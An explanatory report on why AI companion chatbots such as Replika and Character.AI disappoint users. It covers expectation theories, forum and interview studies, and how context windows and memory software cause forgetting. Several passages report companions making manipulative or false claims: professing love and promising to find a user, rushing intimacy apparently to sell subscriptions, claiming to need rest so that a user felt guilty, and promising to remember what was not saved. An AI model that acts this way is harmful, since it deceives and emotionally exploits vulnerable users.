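# Why AI companions disappoint their users, and what can narrow the gap

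## What AI companions are and what counts as a mismatch

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, is one of the oldest. Each user gives a single character a name and a gender and may talk to it for years. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, hosts characters that its users write. By May 2026 it had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026).

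Users come to expect an AI companion to remember last week's conversation, keep the same character and still be there next year. Companions often fail to meet these expectations, and users react with anything from irritation to grief. Some of the failures come from the software and its training, and others from companies' decisions about their products.

This report also includes general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, because many people confide in them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covered US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, but these figures count all uses, including work, so they don't show which chatbots people used for companionship. Still, 19% had given their chatbot a name and 28% had told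 it how to treat them. New York and California define AI companions more narrowly in law. New York's definition, as Rijo summarises it, is based on whether a system keeps information across sessions, raises emotional questions unprompted and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Both states exempt systems that companies market for efficiency, which leaves room for argument about whether the laws apply to general assistants.

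Estimates of how many people use AI companions vary widely, mostly because the surveys count different things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a chart from the same survey, puts the figure for companionship at 4%. The Elon researchers arrived at 27% of adult internet users, but their definition includes anyone who uses a chatbot for amusement. Only a fifth of that 27% turn to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's figure. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports the highest estimate, with 35% having tried a companion app and 8% calling themselves frequent users. Its published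 question doesn't name any products, and some respondents may have had ChatGPT in mind. The best guess seems to be that a mid-single-digit percentage of US adults regularly use AI for companionship.

### How a companion produces a reply

An AI companion is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. The model itself retains nothing about the user between messages, so each time the user writes, the surrounding software assembles a new block of text and feeds it in. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the input for Meta's social chatbots as three pieces joined end to end: a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), the instructions for the character, and the conversation so far. The character instructions set up the persona, which includes the character's name, traits and manner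 of speech. The whole input has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account when it writes a reply.

The chats in a long relationship soon no longer fit in that window, so many products add companion memory, which is software that stores facts or summaries from past chats and puts some of them back into the input. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a program that saves recent exchanges as they happen and looks up relevant memories while the user is chatting. It leaves the heavier processing until the user is inactive, when it extracts lasting facts and a profile of the user's personality and merges them with its stored memories, sometimes overwriting older entries.

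Suppose the persona instructions describe Mara, a retired ship's cook, warm and blunt. The memory software has added the line "User's sister Ana has knee surgery on Tuesday." On Tuesday evening the user types "She's out. All fine." The model might reply, "Good. Tell Ana to keep that leg up, and go and eat something." If either the persona or the memory line were missing, the user would see a change in Mara. Without the memory line, the model would probably ask who is out, and without the persona it would give a polite, generic reply about being glad to hear it.

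Preference training and filtering also shape the companion's replies. Preference training adjusts the model towards replies that people prefer, or that a model of people's ratings scores highly. At Meta, annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were; a second model learned to predict those rankings, and its scores steered the chatbot's training. Nie and colleagues describe filtering by classifiers that reject unsafe messages from the user and unsafe replies from the model, so a refusal that seems to come from Mara may come from a separate program. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that what users experience as a single companion is typically made up of such components, sometimes from different companies, and that the provider can alter each one separately.

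### Predictions, demands and beliefs

A user's expectations can be predictive, about what the companion will do (remember my sister's name), or normative, about what it should do (not reject me). Marketing researchers have long distinguished "will" from "should" expectations, but Meirovich and Little complain in *The Delineation and Interactions of Normative and Predictive Expectations in Customer Satisfaction* that much of the literature still confuses them.

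The difference shows when users predict that a companion will do badly but still hold it to a high standard. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a Character.AI user who periodically typed in a summary of the story so far, as a checkpoint for the chatbot's memory. Someone who does that no longer predicts that the character will remember, but clearly still thinks it should.

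Lange argues that when office software fails, its users are disappointed but not wronged, whereas companion users have normative expectations, which Lange calls "claims on conduct." They expect commitment, safety when they confide, and some answerability for how the other party treats them. A normative expectation can still be unreasonable. For example, a user may feel that a companion should never disagree, and the company may have good reasons not to provide that.

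Both kinds of expectation are different from a belief about what the system is. One respondent to the Elon survey wrote that AI doesn't care about them, but that "it is good at making me feel like it does." Lange attributes expectations more to how the interaction goes, including its personal address and recall of earlier disclosures, than to a user's theory of the machine. If that is right, a user can know that the companion is software and still feel let down when its replies turn cold, and reminding them that it is software would only repeat what they already know.

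### Expectancy violations theory

Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher, began developing expectancy violations theory in the 1970s, in work on how people react when someone stands too close or breaks some other unspoken norm. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) explains the theory. People enter an encounter with expectations drawn from social rules, the other party's role and the setting. When behaviour departs from those expectations, people pay closer attention and try to work out what the departure means. They then judge it as better or worse than expected, which is called the violation's valence. When the meaning is ambiguous, their judgement depends a good deal on how much they value the other party, called reward valence, because people give the benefit of the doubt to those they like.

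An expectancy violation is behaviour that departs from what the user expected, for better or worse. Behaviour can be expected or unexpected, and either kind can be welcome or unwelcome, which gives four combinations.

| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Unexpected** | Positive violation: the companion asks about a job interview that the user mentioned once, weeks ago | Negative violation: an affectionate companion accuses the user of cheating |
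| **Expected** | Positive confirmation: the usual kind message arrives at bedtime | Negative confirmation: the companion forgets the user's job, as it always does |

The accusation of infidelity is a real case from the interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026). Another woman in the same study had started a romance with a character based on a book she didn't know. The character seemed a gentleman at first, but later it told her that she looked like an idiot, and when she mentioned a party it told her not to put on her dress. The character in the book had a mental illness, so this negative violation may have come from the model following its persona instructions faithfully rather than from a malfunction.

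Users do not always welcome behaviour that is more humanlike than they expected. In *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020) collected reviews of Replika from its early years. Many reviewers were delighted that it listened and remembered. One, whose Replika had confessed to liking her, said the exchange felt very real and "really freaked me out." Another had received odd messages and didn't know whether to be "scared or impressed."

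Burgoon and colleagues tested the four combinations on computer agents in 2016. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated the agents that pleasantly surprised them highest as working partners, above the human partners. Contrary to prediction, unpleasant surprises did no more damage than unpleasant behaviour that people had expected. The experiment involved working partners rather than intimate ones, but it casts doubt on trying to fix a companion's faults by warning users about them, since a warning turns a negative violation into a negative confirmation.

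What happens after a failure may matter more. Ammari and colleagues analysed the ChatGPT logs of 36 undergraduates and found that ChatGPT's apologies, in which it admitted and corrected an error, were the strongest predictor of heavier use the following week. When ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, that predicted lighter use. The researchers interpret the apology as a positive violation of expectations, since people don't expect a chatbot to repair its mistakes well. The sample is small, though, and a student working on a heavy assignment would both receive more apologies and send more messages.

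### Oliver's expectation-disconfirmation model

Richard Oliver, a marketing scholar, proposed a more arithmetical account of satisfaction in 1980. Its core is a subtraction:

disconfirmation = perceived performance − expectation

Suppose a user tells her companion ten things about her week and predicts that it will bring up eight of them correctly. She thinks it gets five right. Disconfirmation is 5 − 8 = −3, and she is disappointed. A month later she predicts four and again thinks it gets five right. Disconfirmation is now 5 − 4 = +1, so she is mildly and pleasantly surprised, although the software hasn't changed. But if she believes a friend ought to remember nine, the result against that standard is −4 both times. She can be pleasantly surprised and aggrieved at once, and a survey question about only whether the companion "met expectations" won't show which comparison she made.

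It would seem to follow that a company can please its users by lowering their hopes. Oliver's model is less generous than that, because expectation also feeds satisfaction directly: people who expect something good tend to judge it kindly. In a simple linear version, with *E* for expectation, *P* for perceived performance and weights *a* and *b*,

satisfaction = *aE* + *b*(*P* − *E*) = *bP* + (*a* − *b*)*E*

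Better performance always raises satisfaction, but lower expectations raise it only if *b* is larger than *a*, that is, if the surprise matters more to people than the initial optimism. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the user's satisfaction rises from 2 in the first week to 6 a month later. If the weights were equal, it wouldn't change.

The subtraction also assumes that more is better, which is reasonable for memory but not for romance. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* complained that her companion turned every topic into something sexual, yet on a scale of romantic attention it had far exceeded her expectations. Burgoon's scheme is a better guide to behaviour like this because it separates whether an act was expected from whether it was welcome.

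### Changing the behaviour, the expectation or the role

Both theories describe a gap between what users expect and how a companion behaves, and a designer can change either. Changing the behaviour is the obvious course. Over successive versions of Meta's characters, Nie and colleagues cut the share of replies that violated instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%. In *ZifaMem* (2026), Fang, Xu and colleagues found that organised memory raised emotional-intelligence scores by 11.4% compared with pasting in the whole chat history. However, a language model awarded those scores, and users may notice other things. More elaborate behaviour can even widen the gap. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), people found a chatbot with a stable persona more personal than one that kept adapting its style to theirs.

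Labels and reports from earlier users can change what people expect of a chatbot before they use it. Liu and Zhang gave 491 people a description of a health chatbot, along with a report that earlier users had found it better or worse than expected. A favourable report, or a label presenting the system as a professional medical model, made people more willing to use it and made it seem less risky. The participants had not tried the chatbot, so the experiment does not show how they would feel after a month of use.

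The third option is to change the product's role, which alters what counts as appropriate. In the experiments in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), participants imagined asking a company's AI representative for help with an online order. In one version, it first made small talk about the flu season, which violated expectations and made the exchange awkward. The same remark would be appropriate from a companion.

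Role matters most for the normative expectations. Lange argues that better behaviour alone can't fulfil a promise of commitment while the provider is free to rewrite or withdraw the companion, and that a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel expectations the product was designed to produce. Novelists also control their characters completely, and readers grow attached to them, but a novel doesn't invite its reader into a two-way relationship. A company could sell its companion as interactive fiction instead. It would then have fewer promises to keep, but users who came for a partner would no longer have one.

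## What users expect and where those expectations come from

People rarely mention an expectation until something breaks it, so complaints are a good way to find out what they expected. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) studied posts about "bugs" in Replika, which they define as mismatches between what a user expects the software to do and what it does. By that definition, a companion has a bug if it keeps asking after a relative who has died, but not if it can't clean the house, because nobody expected it to.

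### Complaints as evidence of expectations

Vidler and Middleweek drew on posts and comments from Replika's unofficial Reddit forum, from the app's launch in 2017 to 1 January 2021. Of roughly 158,000 posts and comments, 14,081 matched at least one of their 321 search terms. Four lists of terms covered kinds of error, and a fifth covered the language of intimacy, such as "in love with" and "best friend." A post could match several lists. A program also scored each post's sentiment from −1 (wholly negative) to +1 (wholly positive).

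| Kind of error | Posts | Average sentiment | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 3,126 | +0.035 | The app crashes or won't let the user log in |
| Language processing | 2,868 | +0.074 | Replies sound scripted or use the wrong pronoun |
| Contextual understanding | 1,800 | +0.069 | The companion forgets the name of the user's partner |
| Lost progress | 866 | +0.067 | A reset wipes out what months of chat had built up |

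Crashes annoy users of any app, but a Replika user who couldn't log in also couldn't reach their companion. The other complaints are more specific to companionship. These users wanted replies that didn't sound rehearsed, a partner who followed what they were saying, and a consistent memory of their shared past. The word "scripted" appeared 1,378 times, compared with 789 for "bug".

Intimate language appeared in 7,032 posts, or 49.9% of the collection. A post could enter the collection through its intimate language alone, without mentioning any error, so this figure isn't the share of complaints that were about intimacy. Of the roughly 8,000 posts that contained an error term, only 976, or 12%, also contained intimate language. Even that count is doubtful, because the program matched strings of letters. "Connection" was on the intimacy list and "connection error" was on the functional one,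 so a post about bad Wi-Fi would count as an intimate complaint. The abbreviation "erp," for erotic role play, also occurs inside the word "interpret." Vidler and Middleweek haven't checked the matches against a hand-coded sample.

Posts with both error terms and intimate language had an average sentiment score of +0.080, against +0.055 for posts with error terms only. The paper puts a lot of weight on this difference, taking it as a sign that users were expressing love and pain at once. But the difference is tiny, and the paper uses no inferential tests, on the grounds that its data include nearly every relevant post and are not a sample. The difference may also come from the scoring method. The program looks up a post's words in a list, and "love" counts as a positive word whatever the writer is complaining about.

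An update in December 2020 gives better evidence. Users reported that they couldn't reconnect with their companions and that their history together was gone. Posts tripled in the following weeks, and average sentiment fell to +0.102. That is still mildly positive, so the case for grief depends on Vidler and Middleweek's reading of the posts, which they say resembled accounts of bereavement. They don't quote any posts, to protect the writers' anonymity. But a quirk of the word lists can't easily explain why posts tripled, and later updates to companion apps set off similar reactions.

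All of this concerns software older than the models behind today's companions. The complaints about scripted replies may be out of date, but users still want continuity. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* covers 22,374 discussions on Reddit's Character.AI forum from October 2022 to March 2025. Three researchers developed categories from a sample, and an OpenAI model then applied them to the rest. The most common expectation, found in 5,166 discussions (23%), was that a character should follow the context. (The study gives 62% for this category because it counts only posts coded as relevant.) One user called a character by its first name, and it asked who that was. Another produced a DNA test proving their innocence in an interrogation scene, but the detective remained suspicious.

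Another 2,355 discussions were about boundaries. Some users wanted to keep a story suitable for children, while others were testing how much violence the filters would allow. One was alarmed when a stalker character used their full legal name, although they had given it only a first name. The remaining class, with 1,441 discussions, was about training a character to fit its persona. These users expected their effort to improve the result. One wrote a full paragraph of traits for every character, and another warned that characters give one-sentence replies to people who write only one sentence.

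Memory matters for slightly different reasons on the two forums. Many Character.AI users are writing a story with the chatbot, and forgetting disrupts the plot. Someone with a single Replika is more likely to feel, when it forgets, that no one was listening.

Forums also miss the expectations that companions usually meet, because people rarely post to say that a chatbot was patient. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30 of them. People valued constant availability, patience and the absence of judgement, which may be among the strongest expectations users have. A woman whose disability keeps her mostly at home said that her Replika probably wouldn't reject her or walk away. A ChatGPT user said that no human would put up with someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day.

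### Advertising and descriptions

Users have some expectations before they send their first message. Microsoft marketed its chatbot Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear" and described another, Tay, as an AI with "no chill." Both used the same underlying technology. Xiaoice gained millions of users, while Tay attracted trolls and Microsoft withdrew it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues suspected that the descriptions contributed to this difference, although they accept that they can't explain all of it.

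In one study, 260 people planned a holiday with what they thought was an AI agent. A human operator typed the replies, without knowing how the experimenters had described the agent to each participant. Some descriptions, such as a toddler, suggested warmth without much competence, and others, such as a shrewd executive, suggested competence without warmth. People who expected less competence rated the agent better afterwards and were keener to keep using it. By contrast, people who expected more warmth liked the agent more, talked to it for longer and were more willing to cooperate with it.

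Khadpe and colleagues explain this with two older theories, which correspond to the two opposing effects of expectation in Oliver's model. Competence seemed to follow contrast theory, in which high expectations lower people's judgments, and warmth seemed to follow assimilation theory, in which high expectations raise them. A separate study found that descriptions promising both qualities attracted the most people to try an agent. A company therefore has a reason to promise competence even if the promise later disappoints people, and a stronger reason to promise warmth, which didn't disappoint them in this experiment. But the participants were choosing between New York, Berlin and Paris, a task that gave them no chance to find out whether the agent's warmth would last.

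How a chatbot's motives are described can also affect what users think of it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) gave all participants the same chatbot but told some that its motives were caring, some that they were manipulative and others that it had none. Participants who perceived a caring motive found the chatbot more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. This comparison groups people by the motive they perceived, and some of them may have been more trusting to begin with.

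*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such impressions when people use a model. Each of the 162 participants used one of six language models from OpenAI's GPT family or Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, they read a page introducing the model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page was accurate. Another third read about a better model than the one they were about to use. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5. The rest read about a worse model. Everyone then did three tasks with the model they were given: recreating a target image, drafting a message applying for a sales job, and making up funny acronyms from sets of letters.

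The descriptions affected people's ratings before they used the models. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, people who read a page that oversold their model gave it an average of 5.46, compared with 5.33 for those who read an accurate page and 4.79 for those who read one that undersold it. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use followed the same order, with smaller differences. After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, but a smaller gap remained.

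Despite having worse models on average, the oversold group came away thinking more highly of them than the undersold group did of theirs. A page can't oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest models and two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest.

The quality of the work depended on which model people had, not on how it was described, according to scores from GPT-5 that the researchers checked against human raters on a subset. But the descriptions did change how people worked, most clearly on the acronyms. The oversold group sent more, shorter messages and handed in answers closer to the model's wording. The undersold group wrote longer messages and treated the task more as a joint effort.

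The quality of the work also did not predict how people's impressions changed. Whether the model had met their expectations did predict it, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two rating scales, and so did how much confidence they had gained in working with it, at 0.47 and 0.36. The link with expectations is a little circular, since saying that a model fell short is close to saying that you now think less of it. Morabito and colleagues reply that they took the two measurements at different times and on different scales. The link with confidence is harder to dismiss as circular.

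All three were work tasks finished in a single session, so applying the results to companionship is an inference. Descriptions could matter more or less for companions than they did for these tasks. They mattered most for the acronyms, which had no right answer, and a conversation about one's day is even more open-ended and produces no finished work to check. However, the acronyms always came last, so the effect may have come from time spent with the model rather than the kind of task. Companion users also have months to find out what their companion does, so advertising probably influences the first weeks of a companionship more than the first year.

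The results also seem to conflict with the holiday experiment, in which promising high competence lowered people's ratings after use, whereas overselling raised them here. Participants in one experiment read a metaphor and those in the other read a page of scores. The tasks also differed, so it's hard to say which result would apply to a companion.

Users' expectations don't always come from advertising. About a third of the ChatGPT users Manoli and colleagues interviewed had come to use it for emotional support. One man began by asking for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and ended up confiding in it. He got the idea from something in the conversation, not from OpenAI's advertising.

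### Humanlike cues and social habit

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Someone who typed "I am unhappy" might get back "How long have you been unhappy?" Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary tried it and, after a few exchanges, asked him to leave the room, even though she had watched him work on the program for months.

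In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford studied such reactions in the laboratory. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) describes a series of experiments in which a voice from a computer terminal tutored people and then evaluated their performance. Some participants thought the tutor was the computer, and others thought it was a human programmer. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people treated the computer itself as a party to the conversation rather than as a mouthpiece for its programmer, although many of them were experienced computer users. Nass and Reeves concluded that people automatically apply social rules to machines, a thesis known as "computers are social actors".

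If that is right, asking people what they believe about a machine may not reveal how they will treat it. Guingrich and Graziano review a survey in which 469 people each read about one of four characters named Ray, three machines and one human. The survey used standard tests of whether people explain someone's behaviour by their thoughts or wants, and it also asked directly whether Ray had a mind. People did explain the humanlike machines' behaviour this way, but their tendency to do so did not correlate with their answers to the direct question.

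Appearance can also outweigh a description. In another experiment from the same review, 134 people saw either a text chatbot or a humanoid robot with a woman's face, and read that it ran on either a simple algorithm or a complex one with empathy and emotions. They attributed more of a mind to the robot whichever description they had read, which suggests that disclosure may not do much to correct users' expectations.

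Replika supplies many such cues. Manoli and colleagues list an avatar, a name the user chooses, voice calls and a setting for whether the companion is a friend or a romantic partner. In their survey, 27.7% of Replika users believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. The Replika users were also more inclined to see human traits in machines generally, so the app may have attracted people with that tendency rather than persuaded them through its design.

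### What companions say about themselves

A companion also talks about itself. One Character.AI user in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* wrote that a chatbot kept telling her he loved her and would find her in the real world. She knew it wasn't real, and found it upsetting because she half wished it were. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 Chinese-speaking adults about their close relationships with chatbots, most often ChatGPT. One participant had asked ChatGPT why it was "so determined" to say it had chosen her, when surely it had to follow its code.

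Such claims can also backfire. Another interviewee had exchanged only a few sentences with an AI "girlfriend" when it offered to share a secret and said it felt very attracted and wanted to take the next step. The user concluded that the company was trying to create an attachment quickly and sell a subscription. The same words might have been a pleasant surprise after three months.

The model generates "I've missed you" like any other sentence, and it can generate "I'll remember that" whether or not the memory software saves anything. Users may find out by the next day that a promise to remember was false, but they have no way to check a declaration of love, so it tends to leave them in doubt.

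Users who are puzzled by a reply often ask the companion to explain it. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees asked her companion why it had said something unexpected and how they should fix it. She decided that her prompt was at fault and adjusted it, which worked for her. But the explanation was also a generated reply, and a fluent wrong answer would have replaced one false expectation with another.

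Companions can claim to have needs as well as feelings. A woman in Manoli and colleagues' study was discussing unconditional love with her Replika and asked whether loving her that way meant it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted to go on holiday for a week or two to rest. She was heartbroken and begged it to forgive her. She presumably knew that software doesn't need rest, but the reply implied that she had worn out her partner.

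These are individual stories from people who were already attached to a chatbot or looking for intimacy. They show that users take such claims seriously, but not how much the claims add to the hopes users already had.

### What users invest over time

Expectations also grow with use. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, propose three stages. At first, people expect the AI to help with a particular need, such as getting through a lonely evening. If it does, they begin to judge it by how it makes them feel. Eventually they form a settled picture of what the AI is like and how it will respond, and they carry that picture over to the next AI they try. Shu and colleagues based the model on earlier research and haven't tested it, but it would explain why the same lapse might amuse a new user and hurt a long-time user.

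They also argue that chatbots appeal to people partly because they offer support for very little effort. Getting a kind reply at two in the morning does take little effort, but keeping a particular character going takes much more. Character.AI users write definitions, correct replies and delete the ones that spoil the story. A toy maker creates characters to go with the plush toys they sell. One Replika user backs up her chats at least once a month because she is the one with a body and thinks she owes it to her partner.

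Shaping a character can make users feel entitled to more without making their predictions more accurate. After months of this work, a person may know that the character will slip again and still feel that it is partly theirs and that nobody else should change it. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees had made a shy, introverted friend on the Chinese app Xingye, and over time his tone turned flirtatious. She complained that only she was supposed to have the right to change his personality. She compared the change to suddenly losing a close friend, and stopped using the app.

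Replika users similarly speak of "lost progress." The phrase comes from video games, where players expect to keep the levels they earn, and Replika encouraged the comparison by awarding points and levels. A friendship doesn't have a score, but most people would agree that it builds up over time, and that after five years friends shouldn't have to introduce themselves again.

People who have put effort into a companion don't always stay with it. Another interviewee gave up on AI relationships altogether when her AI boyfriend broke down, because she was tired of training new ones. A woman whose relationship with ChatGPT had gone from acquaintance to friend to romantic partner "downgraded" it to friend after a technical failure, which let her expect less of it without leaving. Effort may also be more a result of attachment than a cause, since people who are already fond of a companion will put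 more work into it. Probably each leads to the other, but interviews can't separate the two effects.

### Why knowing that it is software doesn't settle the matter

Hardly anyone in these studies mistook a companion for a human. Manoli and colleagues found that people formed deep attachments and treated the chatbot much like a person, but stopped short of granting it the full standing of one, a pattern they call "bounded personhood". A man who described himself as married to his Replika, and was expecting a virtual child with her, said he was "not ready" to believe that she really had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted it was alive but would hesitate to delete the app, because that would feel like killing it.

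The boundary also protects users' control over their companion. The woman whose Replika had asked for a holiday later erased the conversation from its memory, which she couldn't have done with a human partner. Others wanted to keep the right to switch their companion off. Users can therefore expect a companion to behave like a considerate partner without expecting it to have a partner's freedom to refuse or leave. This partly explains why a refusal can come as such a shock.

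Zhang and Xie describe much the same situation in terms of three kinds of uncertainty. Ontological uncertainty is doubt about what the companion is, and so about whether its care could be sincere. One interviewee knew an algorithm was at work but was still "moved to the point of tears." Several wondered whether they were only talking to themselves, especially when the chatbot agreed with everything they said.

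Structural uncertainty is doubt about the company, the software and the rules behind the companion. Users don't know whether the next update will change their companion, or whether its affection serves them or the company's sales. One person compared the system's blocking of ChatGPT's messages to a girlfriend who kept disappearing out of nowhere. Normative uncertainty is doubt about which social rules apply, such as whether an AI partner should be faithful or whether it is wrong to have one as well as a boyfriend. One woman decided that having both wasn't wrong, since her boyfriend gave her practical support and the AI gave her emotional support.

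Zhang and Xie think their interviews count against the idea that people respond to computers socially without thinking. Their interviewees thought about it a great deal and moved between seeing a partner and seeing a machine, often after a technical failure. But the interviewers had asked specifically about moments of doubt and confusion, so they were bound to hear a lot of reflection. Most of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees described both reactions. The conversation felt natural while it was happening, and that seemed impossible only when they stopped to think about it. The automatic response and the considered belief can coexist because they mostly occur at different times.

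People also attach expectations to roles, which doesn't depend on any confusion about minds. A patient expects a receptionist to be civil whatever the receptionist privately feels, and a user who has set up a romantic partner expects it to act like one. During a role-played date, one of Zhang and Xie's interviewees watched her AI partner chat happily and at length with someone of the opposite sex. She was really hurt, and said that a romantic AI partner should have been loyal. She also thought the cause was probably her own settings, which had been rather vague. That explanation doesn't contradict her view of how a partner should behave.

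Some users maintain their expectations by treating the companion as separate from its software. The Replika user who backs up her chats once received a message describing sexualised violence and had nightmares for several days. She didn't conclude that her companion was cruel. When a Replika says something hurtful, she reminds herself that "this is not them" but programming that they don't control. People in the tutoring experiments dealt with the computer and seem to have given little thought to its programmer. She usually treats her companion the same way, but blames the programmer when it misbehaves.

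## Why companions forget

Forgetting was a common complaint on Replika's forum before 2021, and people who use far more capable models still report it. "Forgetting" can refer to several different faults, and fixing one can make another worse. The easiest way to tell them apart is to trace what happens in the software to a single thing the user shares.

Suppose a user writes to Mara, the invented ship's cook from earlier: "Dad died this morning. The cricket was still on in his room." Mara's replies can take this into account for now, because the message is in the context window with the rest of the conversation.

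### How a disclosure leaves the context window

Companies measure the window in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Danisan (2026), in *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, gives 32,000 tokens as the size for ChatGPT's entry-level paid plan. As an illustration, let the persona instructions take up 2,000 tokens and the average message 100:

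(32,000 − 2,000) ÷ 100 = 300 messages

If Mara and the user exchange 100 messages a day, the window holds three days of conversation. On the fourth day the software drops the message about the father's death to make room for newer ones, and the model no longer has any record of it. Other products have smaller windows. Danisan gives a reported figure of 3,000 tokens for the free version of Character.AI, which leaves room for fewer than 30 messages of this length after the persona is included. A company can also shorten the history deliberately, as the companion app Chai did.

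A hundred messages a day is realistic for a heavy user. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains ten people's real conversations with a companion app, 27,218 messages in all. The busiest user and their companion exchanged about 110 messages a day for nearly four months. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread. When a message did, the nearest earlier message it needed was typically 450 messages back and the furthest 2,157, so a window of 300 messages would usually miss both.

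For someone who writes 50 of those 100 daily messages, 3.4% comes to one or two a day. These are also the messages that show a user whether the companion has remembered anything. But the estimate comes from only ten people. Two of them supplied 73% of the messages, and three supplied none that needed older material.

### What the memory software keeps

Companion memory uses short notes to preserve information that no longer fits in the model's context window. A note such as "User's father died in March" is accurate but omits details from the conversation, such as what the user said about cricket.

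Other notes are wrong. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that memory software had written about test conversations and found that about a fifth contained a claim the conversations didn't support. One conversation was about a woman who hoped to found a sports academy and had supportive friends, but the software wrote that she was actively building the academy with their support.

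The errors seem to accumulate when software repeatedly condenses its own notes. At first, notes by Qwen, an open model, were wrong in 12% of cases about whether an event had happened, was planned or was uncertain. By the fourth round, they were wrong in 93%. With Google's Gemma, the figure rose from 16% to 78%. An error of this kind could turn "User is afraid her father will die" into "User's father died." The sets of notes differed between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase in errors.

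### How the software misses a stored memory

After some months the notes no longer fit in the window either, so the software fetches only a few for each reply. A common method converts each note and the user's new message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software then scores how closely each note's list matches the message's list.

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the problem. In this example they stand for sport, home and loss, and all the values are invented. Months after the death, the user writes, "Someone put the cricket on and I had to leave the room." This message has the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Each note's score comes from multiplying its values by the message's matching values and adding the products, so the first note below gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0.80.

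| Stored note | Sport | Home | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User plays cricket on Saturdays | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| User shares a flat with two friends | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| User's father died in March | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.17 |

If the software fetches the top two, Mara asks whether the flatmates were being noisy. The note about the father is still stored, but it isn't fetched because nothing in the new message resembles it. If the note had kept the detail about the cricket, its values might have been 0.7, 0.3 and 0.65, and it would have come second with a score of 0.74.

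Matching by keyword has the same weakness. Behnam and colleagues found that when a message in the real conversations depended on something outside the thread, a keyword search put a needed message in its top five results only 24.8% of the time. The five latest messages included a needed one 2.2% of the time. Replies written using ten keyword matches scored no better than replies written with no context.

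*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested matching by meaning, which Behnam and colleagues did not, on simulated emotional support conversations. The four past sessions that the software fetched contained 65% of the relevant material. Finding it is probably harder in real chat, because the searches used explicit questions about the user's past, and these tend to share more words with the answer than a spontaneous message does.

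### Five kinds of memory failure

| Failure | What went wrong | What the bereaved user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The software never stored the fact, or didn't fetch it | "How's your dad?" |
| Distortion | A summary changed the fact | "I hope your dad pulls through." |
| Outdated fact | An old note survived alongside the new one | "Is he still in hospital?" |
| Invented memory | The model supplied something the user never said | "I remember you telling me about the funeral." |
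| Unwelcome recall | An accurate memory came up at a bad moment | The user asks for a joke and gets condolences |

Users can't reliably tell the causes apart, since a missing, garbled or stale note can lead a companion to ask "How's your dad?" Researchers can identify the cause by testing each stage separately. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial memory systems on 30,073 exchanges with 20 invented users, comparing the systems' notes with a list of what they should have saved. MemOS saved 74% of the facts, Mem0 43% and Memobase 15%. When a fact later changed, MemOS updated its notes correctly 62% of the time, and the other systems did so between 5% and 47% of the time. Nearly all the failures were omissions.

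GPT-4o then answered questions using each system's notes. With notes from MemOS, the best system in all of these tests, it got 67% right, gave a false answer to 15% and lacked the information for the rest. MemOS comes from MemTensor, where several of the researchers work.

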